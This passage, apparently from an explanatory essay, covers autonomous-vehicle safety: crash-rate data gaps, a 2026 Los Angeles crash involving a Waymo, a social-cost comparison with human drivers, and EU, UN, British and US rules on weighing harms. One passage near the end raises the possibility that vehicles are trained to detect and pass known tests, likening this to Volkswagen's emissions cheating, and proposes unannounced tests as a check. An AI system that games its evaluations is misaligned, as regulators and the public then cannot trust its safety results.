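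Outsiders can't calculate a company's crash rate without its mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. From 2021 to 2024, Cruise had 50 crashes that a person would probably have reported to police and Zoox had 10. Zoox's total could be excellent or terrible, depending on how far its cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every reporting company, which doesn't require mileage but also doesn't produce crash rates. If a company has a small share of intersection crashes, its cars may handle intersections well or may crash often everywhere else.

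Automated vehicles can cause harm that never appears in a crash report. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. If a patient died because a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance, none of the measures above would include the death.

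### A crash in Los Angeles, July 2026

Early one morning in late July 2026, a crash on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles left a woman critically injured and four other people complaining of pain. According to Waymo, a car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo vehicle (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). Police were still investigating the cause, and the first report did not make clear whether the injured woman was the pedestrian.

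Waymo's method classifies a crash by the worst injury anywhere in the sequence, so this would count as a serious-injury crash once a police report confirmed the severity. Waymo's liability insurer might record nothing if the other driver was responsible. Both records would be correct. Including the crash in a comparison with human drivers is fair because the human benchmark also includes people whose cars are hit in the same way. But its inclusion would not mean that the Waymo had critically injured someone.

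A useful record would list separately how badly people were hurt and what the automated car contributed to the harm. Fault alone is not enough to measure that contribution, because a robotaxi can add to the harm of a crash that somebody else caused, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023.

The second column would also have to include some crashes that are missing from the first. If a robotaxi brakes or swerves and two other cars collide as a result, the robotaxi counts as involved under the federal order. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison when nothing touched its car. This is reasonable because police data also omit untouched human-driven cars, but it leaves out harm that the robotaxi may have caused.

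### Social cost per million miles

Putting a price on each crash combines the measures into a single figure. The estimate below uses the 2019 crash costs and these inputs:

- Waymo's data supply the injury crashes. The IIHS sample supplies the rest, including 308 bumps involving driverless Waymos that a person wouldn't have reported.
- About six of the 58 severe human crashes would be fatal, at the IIHS rate. With one death or one serious injury in each, severe crashes cost $3.0 million on average, and the same figure serves for Waymo.
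- Every other injury crash hurts one person, at the average cost of minor and moderate injuries, $101,000.
- Crashes with reportable damage and no injuries damage two vehicles. The smaller bumps cost an assumed $1,000 each.

| Worst outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Cost per crash | Waymo, cost per million miles | Human drivers, cost per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.011 | $3.0 million | $33,200 | $640,300 |
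| Lesser injury | 0.66 | $101,000 | $67,300 | $361,400 |
| Reportable damage only | 0.86 | $10,502 | $9,000 | $24,700 |
| Smaller bump | 6.2 | $1,000 | $6,200 | No records |
| Total | 7.7 | | $115,700 | $1,026,400 |

On these figures, Waymo's crashes do 89% less harm per mile than human drivers' crashes. The human total is about $1.03 a mile, well above the national average of 40 cents, because city streets are more dangerous than most roads and the calculation counts the full cost of a crash once for each vehicle in it.

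Severe crashes account for about 3% of human drivers' crashes in the table and 62% of the cost. For Waymo, they account for about 0.14% of crashes and 29% of the cost. Crashes without injury make up 91% of Waymo's crashes but only 13% of its cost, so halving their number would barely change the result.

One more death would add $41,500 per million miles to Waymo's figure, about as much as 1,070 ordinary two-car crashes with no injuries. Chance alone could also have kept the number of severe crashes low. With three severe crashes observed, the long-run average for the same distance could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8, which would put Waymo's total between $89,000 and $179,000. If all three had been fatal, the total would be $207,000.

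The cost of a severe crash is uncertain too. Police officers at the roadside judge injuries more crudely than doctors do, and some people they record as incapacitated turn out to have moderate injuries. Halving that cost would still leave Waymo's total 86% below the total for human drivers.

How a single crash is counted matters more. Counting the Los Angeles crash as a critical injury, over the same mileage, would add about $22,000 per million miles and raise Waymo's total by almost a fifth, even though Waymo says its car did nothing to cause the injury.

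## What do regulators require automated vehicles to weigh?

Many regulators have to decide whether a car may drive itself long before it has a safety record, which takes years to build. They can set a required outcome, such as a limit on how many people the cars may hurt, or require a process, such as audits of how a company manages safety. They can also regulate the objective itself by specifying how the software must weigh one person's safety against another's, or against time and property. So far they have relied mostly on outcomes and processes.

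| | Status in December 2026 | Outcome | Process | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force | Overall risk no higher than with a human driver | Audits, documentation and tests | Life comes first, and people outside the car don't rank below its passengers |
| United Nations | Voted through, not yet in force | As safe as a competent and careful human driver | Safety management, evidence of safety and monitoring | Reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions |
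| Great Britain | Act passed, safety principles in draft | As safe as careful and competent drivers, with safer roads overall | Authorisation and yearly reports | In draft: minimise harm to everyone |
| United States | Existing vehicle safety law | No general standard for driving software | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | None |

### The EU puts life first but gives no number

In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it freely. The rules for vehicles that drive themselves come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Four of them concern the objective:

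- The car must give the highest priority to protecting human life.
- If every option endangers somebody's life, the car must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.
- It must not put the protection of people outside the car below that of people inside.
- Its strategy for avoiding or softening collisions should take account of how vulnerable each road user is.

The German statute gives priority to life only when harm is unavoidable, but the EU priority also applies in ordinary traffic. Taken literally, the EU rule would keep the car parked, because all driving carries some risk to life. The same list of requirements also requires the car to avoid disrupting traffic, so some trade-off must be allowed, but the regulation doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable to avoid a given amount of disruption.

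The nearest thing to a rate is in a formula for buses. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, so when another vehicle cuts in, the formula assumes that a bus carrying them brakes at only 2.4 metres per second squared. For a pedestrian or cyclist it assumes 6, the same as for a car with everyone belted in. The regulation thus allows more danger to the people on the bus to protect a pedestrian or cyclist than to protect someone in another vehicle.

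The outcome rule requires that the overall risk to occupants and other road users be no higher than with a human driver in a comparable service and situation. A footnote suggests a benchmark of one death per 10 million hours, though manufacturers may propose another. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with roughly one per 90 million for US drivers in 2019. The benchmark doesn't count injuries or distinguish who dies. A company's cars would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they meet the benchmark. That is nearly three times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had driven by June 2026.

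Approval therefore depends heavily on tests and simulations. In towns and on country roads, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at walking pace. If something such as a parked vehicle hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting them.

This second rule is stricter the closer the person is when they step out, but it doesn't fix a distance. It suggests using the tests of Euro NCAP, a consumer crash-testing programme, as guidance. On the earlier street with parked cars, where the car needs 1 second to respond, it can comply only up to about 34 km/h if someone steps out 15 metres ahead. That is close to the 32 km/h that was best when counting the full social cost. If they step out 24 metres ahead, the car can comply at 50 km/h. A car that reacted in a quarter of a second, roughly the reaction time used in the regulation's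 own formula, could comply at 50 km/h even at 15 metres, though it would still hit the person at about 27 km/h. The rule therefore encourages fast reactions more reliably than slowing down beforehand.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the four rules unchanged. It added requirements for cars that park themselves, which may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone in their path. It also began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle, starting with these parking systems, but the limit still applies to robotaxis.

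### The UN rules leave the method to manufacturers

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026. The regulations consist of two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own.

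The text for countries that approve vehicles is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect in late January 2027.

The other text is a global technical regulation. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft, which requires an automated vehicle not to cause a collision and to aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft has no numerical performance requirements. Like the benchmarks that count only at-fault crashes, a ban on causing collisions doesn't cover the harm a car can add to a crash it didn't cause. The duty to reduce severity partly fills that gap, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give a passenger's injury relative to a cyclist's.

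The drafters relied more on company processes than on tests with a pass mark, as their Japanese co-chair told the forum in March 2026. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, reproduces the record of that meeting. The company has to run a safety management system, monitor its cars on the road and present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

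The general standard is that an automated vehicle should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they define that driver and apply the concept, and authorities would not presume that any one approach is better. One company could then compare its cars with crash statistics for sober drivers, while another used a list of good driving habits. An authority would have trouble telling which company's cars were safer.

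China's representative told the drafting group in January 2026 that the Chinese national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. It probably shares the UN draft's general structure, but the extra detail could make it stricter about particular harms.

### Britain's draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to publish a statement of safety principles to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft with ten principles. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's article *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026)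 reports that the statement was still a draft in late November, when members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles. In Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025), a minister says the Act should be fully in effect in the second half of 2027.

Two of the principles come close to being rules about the vehicle's objective. Under Principle 6, vehicles should minimise risk to occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should interact safely with everyone, especially the people most at risk in a collision.

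The word "disproportionate" could allow automated vehicles to make some road users less safe. Suppose a fleet halved deaths among people in cars but raised pedestrian deaths by 5%. The company could argue that such a small increase was proportionate to the benefit. In its consultation paper, the department takes the stricter position that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. But the Act requires ministers to have particular regard to the principles, not the consultation paper, when they authorise a vehicle, so the final wording of the principles matters.

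The Act would have allowed a standard higher than careful and competent driving. The department chose not to set one because industry told it that nobody had defined or measured such a standard, and because extra requirements might delay cars that would save lives. It argues that careful and competent drivers are already safer than average.

It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to produce reliable figures, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and the results would arrive after ministers had to decide. These are good reasons not to demand a target at authorisation, but weaker reasons not to set one for later, because the Act already requires a yearly report on how the vehicles perform.

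Examiners would look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, much as they do in a driving test. The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the rules can deal with it better. A vehicle could therefore satisfy all ten principles without anyone checking what its objective contains.

### US officials price lives, but US cars don't have to

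American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. No federal standard appears to require driving software to put a value on a life or to weigh a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's. NHTSA acts mainly after something has gone wrong, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

The same government does price lives when it writes rules. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, officials must prepare an economic analysis for every proposed and final rule, and some of these analyses use the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose NHTSA considered a braking requirement that would cost $100 million and prevent 20 deaths a year. At $14.2 million per death, the benefit would be $284 million, so the rule would pass a cost-benefit test. Without the rule, a company could price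 a death at $2 million and leave the brakes as they were, because the benefit would then be only $40 million.

Even if NHTSA adopted the rule, it would determine only how the car brakes in the situations the rule covers. The company's own weights would still determine how fast the car passes a parked van. This division makes some sense because governments don't ask human drivers to calculate the value of a life either. But officials could inspect the weights in many planners, which they can't do with a human driver.

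US legislation has so far concentrated on process. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a SELF DRIVE Act that would have required companies to submit safety assessments. It never became law, and members of Congress have introduced new versions since. The government has published the UN's draft technical regulation in the Federal Register, which covers the driving task, interactions with users, safety management and testing. Adopting the draft would introduce a general duty to avoid and soften collisions, but would still not specify how to weigh different harms.

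### Safer than which human driver?

The EU, UN and British rules all compare automated cars with human drivers, and the result depends heavily on which drivers are used. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A company could therefore look much safer than average just by operating on safer roads.

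New safety equipment can also make driving software look safer than it is, an effect Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance in older cars and 70 in new cars with automatic emergency braking. If the software has 90 crashes over the same distance in the same new cars, it has 10% fewer than people driving older cars, but 29% more than people driving the new ones. A fair test would compare the software with people driving equally modern cars.

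It is also unclear how much safer the cars should be. Koopman and Widen cite a survey in which people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement. Other researchers have argued for deploying cars that are only 10% safer, since people would die while waiting for better ones. That argument is strong if the cars really are 10% safer. But Koopman and Widen point out that Britain has about one road death per 192 million miles, so nobody can confirm a 10% improvement in deaths during the first years of a small fleet. One faulty software update could also cause a cluster of severe crashes across the whole fleet, a risk left out of forecasts that assume cars fail independently.

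### Fewer deaths overall, more deaths on foot

A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous for some people. Koopman and Widen quote the engineer Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may reject such a vehicle even though it saves 900 lives on balance.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Software doesn't drink or fall asleep, so it might prevent many of the crashes in which a car hits a tree and kills its own driver. If it were also poor at detecting people in the dark, pedestrian deaths could rise. The table shows an invented fleet of this kind. The human total is close to the US average for 2019.

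| Deaths per 10 billion miles | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 26 | +30% |
| Total | 100 | 66 | −34% |

The fleet passes any test based on total deaths. It also passes on full social cost, since 34 fewer deaths are worth about $480 million at the current value of a statistical life. It would fail if regulators tested each group separately.

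So a group test measures social cost more precisely, but it also adds a judgement about fairness, because people who never ride in the cars would bear extra risk so that passengers could be safer. It can also reveal a fault that engineers can fix. If better sensors brought pedestrian deaths back to 20, the total would fall to 60. But banning the fleet until then would lead to 34 more deaths for every 10 billion miles that people drove instead. In a case like this, an order to fix the fault by a deadline seems better than a ban.

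A European Commission expert group took a stricter view in its 2020 report on the ethics of automated vehicles. As Koopman and Widen summarise it, the first recommendation was that no category of road user should face a higher risk of harm, even if total harm falls. The fifth was that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. For example, a car might leave a cyclist more room than a human driver would.

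The 2022 regulation adopted only part of this. It says cars should take vulnerability into account, but it defines unreasonable risk by the total risk to everyone. It also requires evidence that risk is no higher than with a human driver in each relevant type of situation. When a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, nearly all the danger is to the pedestrian, so the requirement works much like a group test there. It would work less well when a car overtakes a cyclist with a lorry coming the other way, because a lower risk to the passengers could offset a higher risk to the cyclist.

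Koopman and Widen want regulators to apply several tests at once. Being safer than human drivers overall would be necessary but not sufficient. Companies would also have to limit shifts of risk onto vulnerable people, avoid driving that would be negligent if a person did it, follow industry safety standards and fix specific dangerous features. They give the example of a fleet that halves road deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. Few regulators would accept that, and the Waymo recalls show that a fault confined to school buses is realistic.

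Every extra group also makes a false alarm more likely. If a regulator tested ten groups and each test wrongly failed a safe fleet 5% of the time, a fleet as safe as human drivers for every group would fail at least one test about 40% of the time. Using a few broad groups, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in vehicles, would keep the false alarm rate manageable. The shift of risk also remains possible but unproven. Waymo reports a larger reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians than in injury crashes overall.

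### Four ways to regulate the weights

Scenario tests can show how a car weighs different harms without anyone reading its software, so they suit learned systems. It is hard to tell whether a car gives injuries little weight or estimates the danger as low, but pairs of tests can separate the two. An examiner could have the car pass between a dummy cyclist and a heavy lorry, then replace the lorry with a soft foam copy that the car has been told is harmless.

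The cyclist moves the same way both times, so the car should make the same prediction about the cyclist. If the car drives closer to the cyclist only when the lorry is real, the difference in distance shows how much of the cyclist's safety it gives up to protect its passengers. That would be direct evidence of whether the car follows the EU's rule about people outside the car.

Companies might train their cars to pass known tests, or even to detect them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests. Examiners can vary the tests without notice and compare the results with how the cars behave in traffic. EU authorities already have to check a vehicle's behaviour in real driving as well as on a track.

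Disclosing the weights would be cheaper and could expose a bad priority before it hurt anyone. An inspector who read that avoiding an obstruction ranked above waiting for a school bus could have objected before any car drove past a bus. Companies will reply that their objectives are trade secrets. A possible answer is in the EU regulation, which lets manufacturers retain confidential safety analyses, including those on how the car makes decisions, but requires them to make these available to inspectors and keep them for ten years after production ends.

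Learned systems are harder to inspect because they may have no readable weights. A company could still disclose the reward it used in training, and inspectors could run the software through pairs of simulated scenes to infer the rest. Even with readable weights, inspectors would also need the predicted probabilities. A planner that values a death at $14.2 million but underestimates its probability tenfold drives as if a death cost $1.42 million.

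**Limits on harm per mile for each group** have the advantage of measuring what happens to people, however the software works. Their main drawback is that evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose a regulator wants an 80% chance of catching a fleet that is 30% worse for pedestrians than human drivers, and a 5% chance of wrongly failing one that is equally safe. The fleet must drive far enough that human drivers would be expected to have about 75 cases over the same distance. For pedestrian and cyclist deaths, at the rate in the table above, that is about 38 billion miles. For crashes that injure a pedestrian, at the human rate in Waymo's comparison, it is about 220 million miles, which Waymo has already driven.

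Limits based on injuries are practical only for large fleets. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have between three and four such crashes on average, and chance alone would produce seven or more about 6% of the time. A start-up would have to rely on tests until it had driven further. Companies could also lower their figures by keeping to roads without pedestrians, so the regulator would have to compare each fleet with human drivers on the same streets.

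**Charges per unit of harm** would make a company pay the full social cost of each injury, much like paying damages to the state. As with strict liability, nobody would have to judge the software. On the earlier estimate, Waymo would pay about 12 cents a mile for its crashes.

Human drivers wouldn't pay the charge, although their crashes do about $1.03 of harm a mile in the same cities. If higher fares led someone to drive five miles instead of taking a robotaxi, expected harm would rise by about $4.50. A refund per mile, fixed in advance, would largely solve this problem. With a refund of 12 cents, a fleet with Waymo's record would pay nothing on balance, but one more moderate injury would still cost it about $474,000. The regulator would also have to require insurance, because the charge for a single death could bankrupt a small company. It would have to audit crash reports too, because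 companies would save money by hiding injuries.
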